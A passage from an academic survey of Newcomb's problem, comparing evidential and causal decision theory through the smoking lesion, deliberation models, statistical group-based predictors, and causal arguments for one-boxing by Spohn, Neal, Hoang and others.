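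The student needs to know what Cassandra asked and what Cassandra would infer from the answer. Neal changes the story so that the student has just come to philosophy from a career in military intelligence and has not heard what other students think. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of what such students usually do, and so of the forecast. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, her choice is weaker evidence of the forecast, even if Cassandra is right about 99% of philosophy students.

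### Influences that the agent cannot see

Even an agent that knew its beliefs and desires perfectly might not be able to foresee its own slips. Armendt discusses Bas van Fraassen's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both inform. They reason alike, so each prisoner's choice is evidence of the other's until self-knowledge screens off that evidence. Van Fraassen added that either prisoner might choose one act and do the other by mistake, and that when one slips the other tends to slip too. A prisoner cannot learn about a coming slip by examining his reasons, so his act remains evidence about what the other prisoner does, and EDT can still recommend silence. Similarly, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem could foresee slips, the agent's act would remain evidence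 about the prediction even after self-examination, and EDT could still recommend taking only one box.

Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common causes and decision theory*, defended EDT with assumptions about rational deliberation rather than about the nature of causes. Armendt reports their argument that an agent should not apply standards of rational choice if it believes that its act will match the state of the world however it deliberates, and that EDT goes wrong only to the extent that these standards are inappropriate. Armendt replies that a tendency to slip can be far too weak to make an act inevitable. As long as deliberation still makes a difference, the agent has a decision to make and needs correct advice. Armendt's reply seems right, especially since a very weak correlation is enough to change EDT's recommendation when the prizes are so unequal.

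A more serious difficulty is that the common cause might influence which decision rule the agent follows. Everyone in Newcomb's problem has the same information about the setup and wants as much money as possible, so people who choose differently probably differ in their rule or in how well they apply it. Eells dismissed this possibility, arguing that a common cause cannot affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that people can try hard to be rational and still be wrong about decision theory for decades.

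Ahmed had a different reason for dismissing it. He argued that a realistic lesion would cause smoking even in people who had never heard of its connection with cancer. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice for these people, so the lesion could not affect their smoking by converting them from one theory to the other. It would have to work some other way, such as through desire.

Neal accepts this reasoning for Ahmed's version of the case but not for his own, in which everyone knows about the correlation. He describes how such a case could arise. In the past, everyone wrongly believed that smoking and cancer were correlated, though not that smoking caused cancer. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others abstained. Researchers later found a real correlation, but when they randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain, they found that smoking had no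 effect on cancer. Interviews showed that smokers and abstainers had the same beliefs and desires. The only remaining explanation seems to be something that affects both health and the rule people follow.

Neal admits this is implausible, but thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual story. Ahmed himself allowed, when discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma, that a common cause might affect how people deliberate. In Neal's case, the agent notices no craving that sets it apart from others, and deciding to smoke is evidence of a higher risk of cancer. Neal still thinks the agent should smoke. He compares the case to noticing that people who seem rational get cancer more often, which would hardly be a reason to act irrationally.

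An evidentialist might use her own acceptance of EDT as a metatickle. If most people with the lesion are causalists, she can infer from it that she probably does not have the lesion and may as well smoke. But most other evidentialists abstain, so by smoking she would be acting like the people with the lesion, and she would have reason to wonder whether the figures for evidentialists apply to her. If she then decides to abstain, she is a typical evidentialist again, and smoking again seems harmless. Whether she smokes may depend on where this reasoning stops.

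### Deliberation that changes the evidence

Eells and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey assumed that an agent would have the self-knowledge it needed by the end of its deliberation. Skyrms used a mathematical model to investigate whether it would. In the model, which Huttegger describes, the agent assigns a probability q to ending up taking both boxes. As it deliberates, it raises q if two-boxing currently has the higher evidential value, lowers q if one-boxing does, and leaves q unchanged if the values are equal.

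Skyrms also assumed that the agent learns about its own attitudes as it makes up its mind. The difference between the probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing therefore shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Suppose, for illustration, that this difference is 3.2 × q × (1 − q). When the agent is undecided, with q at 0.5, the difference is 0.8, the same as with a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

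One-boxing then looks much better, so the agent lowers q. This also reduces the difference, which falls to 0.001 when q reaches about 0.0003. The two acts are then tied, and the agent stops there, about 99.97% sure that it will take one box. If q fell further, two-boxing would look better and the agent would raise q again. The agent becomes certain of two-boxing only if it starts out more than about 99.97% sure that it will take both boxes. Skyrms described the agent at the tie as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Under EDT either act is arguably permissible for this agent, whereas CDT rules out one-boxing.

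Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent feels some urgency to act and so avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of EDT, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. He adds that it is unclear why urgency would push the agent toward two boxes rather than one.

Huttegger's own model keeps Skyrms's rule for adjusting q but drops the assumption that the correlation vanishes only when the agent is sure what it will do. Instead, the two conditional probabilities move toward each other as long as they differ. The agent may still lean toward one box at first. But when the acts are tied, it keeps reflecting, because the remaining correlation means it may have more to learn about itself. As the difference continues to shrink, the agent comes to favor two-boxing and becomes certain that it will take both boxes. This holds for a large class of models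 because Huttegger makes assumptions about the direction of each change but not its speed.

How quickly reflection shrinks the difference matters to an agent with limited time. If the difference started at 0.8 and each round of reflection halved it, it would take ten rounds to fall below 0.001, so an agent that had to choose after nine rounds would still take one box.

Huttegger doesn't think reflection always removes the correlation. The agent may believe that the predictor knows things about how it decides which the agent cannot discover by deliberating. It then believes that something other than its beliefs, its desires and the rule it endorses is influencing its choice. Huttegger says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", and he regards this as a failure of the agent's effectiveness. A causalist can fail in the same way, although she takes both boxes anyway. But hidden influences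 on choice are common in people, and a predictor with a very good record would be a reason to suspect them.

### Can the agent predict its own choice?

In these models, the agent assigns a probability to its own act. The standard theory in economics does not use such probabilities. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent should not have them, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek defended them. Huttegger sets the dispute aside and assumes they are possible.

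If Spohn and Levi are right, the models have no q to track. EDT also has a problem, because the usual way to calculate the probability of a full box given one-boxing is to divide the probability of "one box and full" by the probability of "one box", which the agent would not have. CDT needs only the probability that the box is full.

Levi worried that self-prediction leaves nothing to decide. An agent that is certain it will choose rationally, and has worked out that two-boxing is rational, must give one-boxing a probability of zero and so can no longer treat it as an option. Another objection is that bets, a common way to measure degrees of belief, may not measure an agent's beliefs about its own acts. The agent can win a bet on its own act by performing it, so the odds it accepts may show what it is willing to do rather than what it expects to do. Defenders of self-prediction can answer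 that a belief may exist even if bets measure it poorly. People often seem to predict their own choices, as when someone still looking at the dessert menu expects to give in.

Bounded agents have a further reason to assign these probabilities, since they may not know where their reasoning will lead. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part can inspect the deciding part and still be unsure what it will do, because the deciding part may change slightly before it acts. Hoang therefore requires the agent to give every option a positive probability. The agent could not calculate the expected payoff of an option it was sure not to choose.

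Suppose an agent must take exactly one of two opaque boxes. A predictor with the same information calculates the probability the agent assigns to taking each box, and puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most one half. The agent can work out where the prize is, but it must also assign a probability of at least one half to taking the other box. Hoang concludes that no agent can guarantee that it will make the choice its own beliefs favor.

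### How much more does the predictor know?

In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has all of the agent's information and perhaps more, and both started with the same probabilities. The predictor calculates a probability w that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with probability w. The agent doesn't know w, but if it learned w, it would adopt it as its own probability. Its current probability of taking one box, p, is therefore the average of the values that w might have. The variance of w, v, measures how widely those values spread around p.

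For any given w, the agent takes one box with probability w and, independently, the box is full with probability w. Both happen with probability w², and the average of w² is p² + v. Dividing by p, the probability of one-boxing, gives the first line below, and similar reasoning gives the second:

Pr(full | one box) = p + v / p

Pr(full | two boxes) = p − v / (1 − p)

The difference between them is v / (p × (1 − p)). Under EDT, one-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing if this difference is at least the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 here. Since p × (1 − p) is the variance of the agent's choice, the difference is also the share of the agent's uncertainty about its choice that it expects the predictor's extra information to remove.

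Suppose the agent thinks it is 50% likely to take one box. If it expects the predictor's figure to be either 49% or 51%, with equal probability, the share is 0.0004. Two-boxing is then better, with an expected payoff of $500,800 against $500,200. If it expects either 40% or 60%, the share is 0.04 and one-boxing is better, at $520,000 against $481,000. An evidentialist has no reason to take one box if the predictor knows nothing more than she does, but she has a strong reason if it is almost certain of her choice. Giving the predictor more information can increase the share but never reduce it.

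Hoang calls the better act "counterfactually" preferable, but he is using EDT's standard. A causalist would use p in both lines and take both boxes whatever the value of v. So the theorem doesn't settle which theory is correct, but it shows how little extra knowledge the predictor needs before the two disagree.

The result also depends on the predictor having all of the agent's information. In practice, the predictor and the agent would probably each know things the other did not. Hoang expects the same general pattern in that case but has not proved it. He also assumes ideal reasoners. He notes, however, that an agent might know its own program and all its inputs and still be unable to tell what it will do without running the program. A predictor with a faster computer could then know more about the choice than the agent does, without having more data.

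More commonly, the predictor's advantage would come from data about other people. Hoang suggests that a philosopher who had posed Newcomb's problem to generations of students might become very good at predicting current students' intuitions. The philosopher could do this without access to anyone's private thoughts, and a student who knew her own mind well might still not know how people like her usually choose.

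## Predictors that rely on statistics about groups

A philosopher who forecasts students' choices from the choices of earlier students needs good records but no theory of the mind. Neal works out how such a predictor could operate with existing technology, though building it would be expensive and would involve lying to a lot of people. Ahmed had called Newcomb's problem a "science-fictional situation", and the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez had challenged those who defend its importance to describe a complete case in which a rational agent would have the required probabilities. Neal offers his predictor as an answer.

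### How the predictor works

The predictor begins by sorting people into categories. Neal notes that groups differ on average in almost everything, and he expects them to differ in how they choose here too. Surveys support this expectation. According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 726 of the 804 readers of the web forum Less Wrong who picked a side in 2012 favored one box (90%), compared with 198 of 490 philosophy faculty (40%). People may choose differently with real money than they do in a survey, but the gap is far larger than the predictor needs.

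Broad categories usually contain many people who take one box and many who take both, so the predictor combines several attributes to make narrower categories. Neal's example uses four attributes, which give 16 categories: whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimeters. An attribute can be useful even if it doesn't influence the choice. Height probably has little influence, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and women may choose differently from men on average.

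The predictor then needs to know how large each category is and what fraction of its members would take one box. It can find the sizes by counting. To find the fractions, it tells a sample of people that they are facing a real Newcomb's problem with a predictor of some stated accuracy, perhaps bribing others to vouch for that accuracy, and records what they do. If the results would let it predict with that accuracy, it can start making real predictions. Otherwise it tries again with new people and a lower stated accuracy, because people may choose differently when they think the predictor is less accurate. Neal concedes that the stated accuracy might have to fall to 0.5, but he thinks that is unlikely.

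Twenty yes-or-no attributes would produce more than a million categories, too many to sample separately. Neal suggests a statistical model in which attributes interact only in pairs, which reduces the number of quantities to estimate from about two million to 231. The predictor could then group everyone to whom the model gives, say, a 10% to 20% chance of one-boxing, and use a fresh sample to measure how often people in that group take one box.

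It might seem that the predictor should simply forecast whatever most people in a category do. But it would then usually be more accurate for one choice than for the other. In one of Neal's examples, category A contains 80% of the population and 5% of its members take one box, while category B contains the other 20% and 55% of its members take one box. Out of 1,000 people, this gives:

| | Take one box | Take both |
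|---|---|---|
| Category A | 40 | 760 |
| Category B | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone in A and one-boxing for everyone in B, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). It can make these rates equal by forecasting one-boxing for about 14% of the people in A, chosen at random. It then correctly predicts 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy these two categories allow.

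In general, let w be a category's share of the population, q the fraction of its members who take one box, and p the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member. Adding up over all the categories,

accuracy for one-boxers = sum of (w × q × p) / sum of (w × q)

accuracy for two-boxers = sum of (w × (1 − q) × (1 − p)) / sum of (w × (1 − q))

The predictor chooses p, the share of each category it forecasts will take one box, so that its accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers both equal R. This can require forecasts that look perverse. Suppose that all the one-boxers belong to a category containing a tenth of the population, and that 40% of its members take one box. To reach the highest equal accuracy, the predictor must forecast one-boxing for 94% of this category, even though most of its members take both boxes.

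Neal describes an experiment from *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) in which Shafir and Tversky pretended to have a predictor of this kind. They told 40 people that a computer program had used their answers to several dozen earlier questions to predict whether they would take only an opaque box, which might hold 250 points, or that box plus another 20 points. They also said that 92% of the people who took only the opaque box had found points in it, against 17% of those who took both. The prizes were worth about a dollar. Although the program did not exist, Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers from their earlier answers. These figures are probably too high, because the rule was chosen using the same 40 people, but they suggest that a real predictor could do better than chance.

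### When the accuracy condition survives

The predictor's record shows that R is right for the population. An agent in the population also has to consider what it knows about itself and the predictor's method.

If an agent knows its category and how the predictor treats that category, the accuracy condition fails. In the example above, an agent that knows it is in B knows that its opaque box is full. It is like the philosophy student who knew what Cassandra had asked her, except that its news is good. An evidentialist in this position would take both boxes.

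If the agent does not know its category, the condition holds exactly, even if the agent knows every other number the predictor uses. In the example, the agent starts out 20% confident that it is in B. Taking one box raises this to 110/150, or 73%, and taking both lowers it to 90/850, or 11%. The box is certain to be full for members of B and has a 14% chance of being full for members of A. The agent therefore thinks the box is 77% likely to be full if it takes one box and 23% likely if it takes both, so in either case it expects the predictor to be right 77% of the time. An agent is much more likely not to know its category if the categories depend on brain volume or a gene than if they depend on age or birthplace.

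An agent may also know its category but not how people in that category choose. Its own choice is then a small sample of their behavior. Taking one box raises its estimate of how many of them do the same, and so its probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Neal thinks most people know very little about how others choose in Newcomb's problem. Stalnaker recalled first assuming that nearly everyone would take both boxes, and that a predictor could therefore be right 90% of the time by predicting two-boxing for everyone.

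Neal calculates what an agent in this position should believe when R is 0.7 and there are two categories. The agent first treats every possible rate of one-boxing in each category as equally likely. It then rules out the combinations that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible and takes its own choice into account. If the categories are equally large, it expects the predictor to be right with probability 0.700. If one contains 80% of the population, the probability is 0.717 for an agent in the larger category and 0.631 for an agent in the smaller one, where a predictor can do poorly without much effect on its overall accuracy.

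The agent also knows things about itself that the predictor does not use, such as whether it has read Nozick's essay or developed a headache while deliberating. Neal represents this knowledge by dividing the population again, into two private groups. The following figures are for a predictor that uses two equally large categories and an agent that knows its category, its private group and the size of each.

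| Sizes of the two private groups | Probability that the predictor is right, for an agent in the larger group | For an agent in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.735 | 0.562 |

The figures are the same whether the agent takes one box or both, apart from small sampling errors. They are lower for the smaller group because the predictor uses the rate of one-boxing in a whole category. An agent's choice is evidence mostly about people who share its private trait, and if those people make up only a fifth of the category, they have little effect on that rate.

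None of these departures from 0.7 would change what EDT recommends. An agent that expects the predictor to be right with probability 0.562 assigns an expected value of $562,000 to one-boxing and $439,000 to two-boxing. If the probability differs between the two acts, EDT recommends one-boxing when the two probabilities add up to more than 1.001. In the most lopsided case that Neal reports, the agent has different expectations about how the two categories choose and belongs to the smaller one. The agent thinks the predictor would be right with probability 0.769 if the agent took one box and only 0.287 if the agent took both. These add up to 1.056, so one-boxing still has the higher evidential value, $769,000 against $714,000. The case no longer meets the accuracy condition, but EDT and CDT still recommend different acts.

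Neal also proves some general results about when the condition holds exactly. Suppose that the agent's initial beliefs would be the same if the categories swapped labels. Learning its own category then gives it no useful information, and it should still expect the predictor to be right with probability R, just like an agent that does not know its category. The result covers categories that the agent knows to be equally large, categories whose sizes it does not know, and private groups.

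The figure of 0.562 is consistent with that last extension, because the agent in that calculation knew it was in the smaller group. An agent that knows only that one group contains 80% of people and the other 20% should assign a probability of 0.8 to being in the larger one. The average is then 0.8 × 0.735 + 0.2 × 0.562, which is 0.700 again. Neal also shows that if the agent's initial beliefs do not favor either choice, it will have the same confidence in the predictor after taking one box as after taking both, though that confidence need not equal R.

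So an agent can meet the accuracy condition even if it knows things about itself that the predictor does not. Neal accepts that whether real people would meet it is an empirical question. They know far more about themselves than two private groups can represent, and some have opinions about how unusual they are. Someone who thinks of a clever new argument for taking both boxes may doubt that the statistics apply to her. The predictor could make such doubts less likely by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that seemingly unusual traits are common within them.

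A resource-bounded agent has another reason to rely on R. Neal needed a computer to calculate his figures for two categories and two private groups, and nobody could do the same for everything a person knows about herself. If the agent cannot tell which of its peculiarities matter, or in which direction, the public figure is a sensible default. Pollock's rules for defeasible estimates also imply this.

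### One forecast for everybody

Neal then simplifies the problem by removing individual predictions. In his impersonal version, the predictor estimates what fraction of a population would take one box. It puts the million in everyone's opaque box if the fraction is more than half, and leaves every opaque box empty if it is less than half. It tells the participants that the fraction is either R or 1 − R, but doesn't say which.

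An agent that knows nothing else can reasonably treat the two possibilities as equally likely. If it also regards itself as typical, it will expect to take one box with probability R if the boxes are full and 1 − R if they are empty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

Pr(full | one box) = (0.5 × R) / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R

The calculation for two-boxing is the same, with an empty box in place of a full one:

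Pr(empty | two boxes) = (0.5 × R) / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R

The agent's credence that the forecast is right is therefore R for either act, so the accuracy condition holds and EDT values each act as it does in the standard problem.

However, the forecast is actually right about everyone who makes the majority choice and wrong about everyone else. With R at 0.8, a population of 100 people must be in one of these two situations:

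| | People who take one box | People who take both |
|---|---|---|
| Majority takes one box, all opaque boxes full | 80 people get $1,000,000 | 20 people get $1,001,000 |
| Majority takes both, all opaque boxes empty | 20 people get $0 | 80 people get $1,000 |

Two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers in both situations. Neal concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument fails here, because if anyone gets the million, everyone does. Two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich only because each takes their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

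An evidentialist can try to revive the taunt by pooling results from more than one population. Suppose the predictor runs the game in many populations, half of each kind. In the pooled results, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. This is Simpson's paradox again, with populations in place of Pollock's gene variants. Neal recognizes the same pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperators can do better on average than defectors if some groups are more cooperative than others and each person plays within their own group. He replies that nobody's decision affects which group they are in. The evidentialist answers that she does not know which population she is in, so the pooled figures are the ones that describe her situation.

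Neither side has to change its view, but the impersonal version makes it clearer what an evidentialist is paying for. By taking one box, she gives up $1,000 for favorable evidence about how strangers behave, since nobody examined her or forecast her choice.

She would learn nothing from this evidence if she already knew how they behave. In the impersonal version there is only one category, so the agent must know which one it belongs to. Neal therefore suggests using a population that people know little about, such as Canadians who have bought a can of tomato soup in the past week. Still, it would take a lot of knowledge to change EDT's recommendation. Neal calculates that in a Prisoner's Dilemma with equivalent prizes, EDT would recommend cooperating unless the agent knew roughly as much as it would learn from watching 1,000 similar people split evenly between the two choices.

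### Arguing from every possible set of causes

Instead of Pollock's single gene, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The Italians mostly eat spaghetti, go to Catholic churches and have read *The Divine Comedy*. The Norwegians mostly go to Protestant churches, have read *Peer Gynt* and don't eat spaghetti. The two groups may also differ in their first inclinations about Newcomb's problem, or in how carefully they think about decisions. A predictor is right about 80% of the townspeople. The agent doesn't know whether it has church membership lists, library records, restaurant bills or everyone's bowling scores.

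An agent about to take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, but it can only guess why. Reading *The Divine Comedy* might incline people toward one box or toward two, or conversations about predestination might have influenced everyone at the agent's church. Neal claims that if the agent knew exactly how its choice was connected to the prediction, taking both boxes would clearly be right, whatever the connection was. He concludes that two-boxing is also right for an agent that doesn't know the connection.

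He thinks people find this harder to see in Newcomb's problem than in the smoking lesion because there are so many possibilities to imagine. A causalist doesn't need to list them, because she takes both boxes in every case. This is an advantage of CDT for a resource-bounded agent. An evidentialist must at least judge whether she is typical enough for her choice to be evidence about the forecast, although a rough judgment is enough because the prizes are so unequal.

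Whether the argument begs the question against EDT depends on what the agent is supposed to know about the causes. Like Pollock's untested agent, it might know how the causes work in general but not which of them have acted on it. An evidentialist in this position would take one box, so she would deny that two-boxing is right for every possible set of causes. Assuming otherwise would beg the question.

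Alternatively, the agent might also know how each cause has acted on it. It could then work out how likely each forecast was, so its choice would give it no further evidence about the forecast, and the evidentialist would agree that it should take both boxes. But Neal would still have to show that the same conclusion holds for an agent who lacks this knowledge. Ahmed's reply to Pollock, that the agent faces a different problem before and after it learns such facts, applies here too. On either reading, someone who accepts EDT can consistently reject a step in Neal's argument.

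Neal does not rely on this argument alone. He says the main support for CDT comes from our intuitions about causes, and he asks evidentialists at which of four cases they start to disagree with him. The first is the ordinary smoking lesion, which affects desire, and the second is his own version, in which the lesion affects people's decision rule. The third is the impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, and the fourth is the standard one. This approach does not beg the question, because it starts from a case in which both sides agree that the agent should smoke.

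An evidentialist would naturally stop at the second case, where she would have to give up a harmless pleasure merely because smokers tend to think differently from abstainers. Many people will find that hard to accept, and it counts against EDT without refuting it. The town example doesn't make this problem worse, but it removes the excuse that the predictor is too mysterious for our ordinary judgments about causes to apply.

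EDT seems less attractive in another of Neal's examples, which is about voting. Under EDT, a selfish voter in a large election might vote because her voting is evidence that people who share her politics will vote too. But suppose she is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerance inclines people to be liberal and conscientiousness inclines them to be conservative, and she supports the liberal candidate. She takes her decision to vote as evidence only about how many conscientious people will vote. Most of them support the other candidate, so under EDT she should stay at home even if voting is no burden to her. Neal calls this reasoning "bizarre". He suspects that one-boxing and its analogues often appeal to us because they coincide with moral feelings about cooperation, and in this case they do not.

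### Why uncertainty might lead people to take one box

Neal quotes Shafir and Tversky, who agreed with him that if the predictor is merely a good judge of character, "you have no reason to take just one box". Yet 65% of the people in their experiment took only one. They suggested that people who are unsure about the state of the world often fail to think through what they would do in each possible state.

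Their evidence came mainly from the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Thinking through uncertainty* reports that many people competed when they knew what the other player had done, whether that was competing or cooperating, but cooperated when they did not know. This violates the sure-thing principle. The same psychologists proposed a reason in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). A person may have one good reason to choose an option if an event occurs and a different reason if it does not. A person who does not know whether the event occurs lacks a clear reason to choose that option and may choose something else.

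They called one form of this behavior "quasi-magical thinking". Magical thinkers believe that imagining a number can influence the roll of a die. Quasi-magical thinkers do not believe this, but they "act as if they erroneously believe that their action influences the outcome". In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, they would take one box as though doing so could put the million in it, while knowing that it could not.

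This may be a good account of what people were doing in the experiment, but their choices alone do not establish it. On the figures participants heard, one-boxing had an expected payoff of 230 points and two-boxing 62.5, so a consistent evidentialist would also have taken one box. Ahmed raised the opposite objection, speculating that participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations, in which case EDT would have recommended both boxes to anyone who knew their own inclination. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this, and adds that people may not have thought very hard about the choice because the stakes were so low and the time so short.

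Defining quasi-magical thinking as erroneous also risks classifying evidential decision theory (EDT) as an error by definition. The economics paper *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond 2008) treats quasi-magical thinking as reasoning that follows EDT. In Hammond's model, many players would all be better off if everyone cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. If enough players treat their own choice as a sign of what the others will choose, they can sustain cooperation and end up better off than if everyone had followed the dominance argument. Hammond calls this "rational folly". If he is right that quasi-magical thinking is the same as EDT reasoning, an evidentialist will accept the description of her behavior but reject the word "erroneously", since she acts on a correlation without supposing that it is causal.

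The psychological account makes a prediction that could separate confused one-boxers from convinced ones. According to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, people obey the sure-thing principle once they know what they would prefer given each outcome. People who take one box because they have not thought the possibilities through should therefore switch when someone points out that they would want both boxes whether the opaque one was full or empty. Evidentialists such as Ahmed already know this about themselves and still take one box.

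## Causal arguments for taking one box

Some one-boxers agree that an agent should consider only what its choice would cause, not what it would be evidence for, but argue that the predictor's method gives the agent some influence over the prediction. Neal argues this for predictors that simulate people, since the agent may itself be the simulation. Other arguments apply even if the predictor only examines the agent and then fills the boxes.

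These arguments distinguish an agent's disposition (a standing tendency to choose in a certain way), its decision (the forming of an intention) and its act (taking one box or two). The act comes after the prediction, but the disposition, and perhaps the decision, may come before it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) presents a causal graph in which the disposition influences both the act and the prediction. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by removing every arrow that leads into it, as though nothing influenced it. This removes the act's link to the prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing. The paper attributes this result to the agent's lack of a model of its own decision procedure, which functional decision theory evaluates instead of the act. But a causalist can keep CDT and ask what a decision made before the prediction would cause.

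### Deciding before the examination

Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find Lewis's reply to "Why ain'cha rich?" self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), he argued that causalists should take one box. He developed the argument with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. You keep the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could intend to.

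Spohn responds by giving the decision its own place in the causal graph, separate from the act. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink therefore brings you $10,000 and a few hours' illness, which is worthwhile by causal standards. At noon you drink, because being decided, in his sense, includes refusing to reconsider.

He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. His graph differs from the one behind Eells's defense of two-boxing in what it takes to be the common cause:

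Eells: hidden feature → prediction, and hidden feature → decision → act

Spohn: decision → prediction, and decision → act

In Eells's graph, an agent that knows its own decision learns nothing more about the hidden feature from its act, so it takes both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision influences the prediction. If the predictor reads decisions correctly 90% of the time, deciding on one box has a causal value of $900,000, and deciding on two has a value of $101,000. EDT gives the same figures for the acts, but in Spohn's graph they measure what the decision causes.

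Spohn denies that this makes him an evidentialist. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he says that people who have the desire should smoke. He would advise against smoking only if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, in which case a rational person would not have the desire. When he removes the decision from his graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow remains from the act back to the earlier prediction. He calls this a "shadow arrow" because it represents the common cause of the act and the prediction, not backward causation. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

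Spohn says his argument depends on decisions having effects besides the acts they lead to. This seems a safe assumption, since people often read one another's intentions from faces and gestures. The timing is more of a problem, because in the usual story the agent may not hear about the boxes until after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

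Viger and colleagues defend one-boxing with a similar idea. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through even though the ball has already left the club. A rational person's mental states fit together over time, and the predictor relies on the same states that lead to the choice.

### Changing one's mind at the boxes

Neal's objection to both accounts is that people can reconsider a view they already hold and reach a quite different one. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has this freedom and ample time to use it after the predictor has filled the boxes. Without that time, EDT and CDT might not disagree, because deliberating before the forecast could influence it. The philosopher Peter Slezak proposed that the predictor could detect a decision in brain activity 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person becomes aware of it. Neal rejects this proposal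 because an agent with less than half a second between the forecast and the choice has no chance to reconsider.

The next table shows what reconsidering would be worth if the predictor reads the agent's decision at the examination with 90% accuracy.

| Decision at the examination | Act at the boxes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $900,000 |
| One box | Both | $901,000 |
| Both | Both | $101,000 |
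| Both | One box | $100,000 |

The best result comes from deciding on one box and then taking both. Spohn rules this out as a plan, because an agent that expects to decide again has not really decided, and the predictor can tell a real commitment from an apparent one. But his argument does not cover an agent that commits sincerely and later changes its mind for reasons it did not foresee. Spohn accepts that this happens. For example, a woman may honestly intend to marry her fiancé and, two weeks later, just as firmly intend not to. His graph represents the agent's view when it first decides, at which point it cannot expect a second decision.

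Once the agent is standing at the boxes, it can change neither its earlier decision nor the forecast. If it reconsiders at that point, CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn has therefore given causalists a good reason to decide on one box before the forecast, but no new reason to take one box if they are still undecided afterward.

The idea of a lifelong commitment is also doubtful for a resource-bounded agent. A person who has never considered whether polar bears live in Africa can answer at once from what she already believes. Newcomb's problem takes much longer to answer, and the agent's conclusion may depend on which argument happens to occur to it. Before it deliberates, there may be no settled answer for it to discover or for the predictor to observe.

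Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), avoids this difficulty by giving different advice for before and after the predictor has gathered its information. Before then, the agent can influence whether it gets the million and should commit itself to one-boxing. Afterward, Burgess thinks the evidence favors two-boxing. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* concludes from both Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

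How long the agent has to commit to taking one box depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor scans the agent's brain, the agent has until the scan. If it reads a gene, as in Pollock's story, nothing the agent decides can affect the prediction. Neal's statistical predictor may respond to some choices, such as whether to study philosophy, but not to a private resolution to take one box.

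Even an agent with enough time may fail to commit itself, because it can foresee that it will want both boxes later. It might avoid this by signing a contract to pay $2,000 if it takes both. Taking both would then leave it $1,000 worse off than taking one, so even a causalist would take one box when the time came to choose. However, the contract changes the payoffs, so this does not show that CDT recommends one-boxing in the original problem.

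EDT and CDT both recommend committing to one box before the prediction, because the commitment causes the opaque box to be full and is also evidence that it is. Burgess thinks that after the prediction, the evidence also supports two-boxing. He argues that the usual calculation for one-boxing uses evidence that the agent would have only if it took one box, and that this evidence is still hypothetical while the agent deliberates. An evidentialist will reply that EDT compares acts by supposing that the agent performs them. Burgess has therefore removed the disagreement between EDT and CDT only for agents who can still influence the prediction.

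### Which theory does better in a population?

A policy-maker who could influence how people make decisions would face a question like that of Burgess's early agent. Arvid Sjölander, of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, analyzes this question in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. His causal graph has these main arrows:

background → decision theory, prediction and act

decision theory → prediction and act

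Background covers everything else the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. The graph also includes the agent's beliefs, which its background and decision theory influence. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. So does Sjölander's own "personal decision theory", which tells agents to maximize their own payoff. He defines CDT as telling them to maximize the average payoff in their population. EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is accurate enough.

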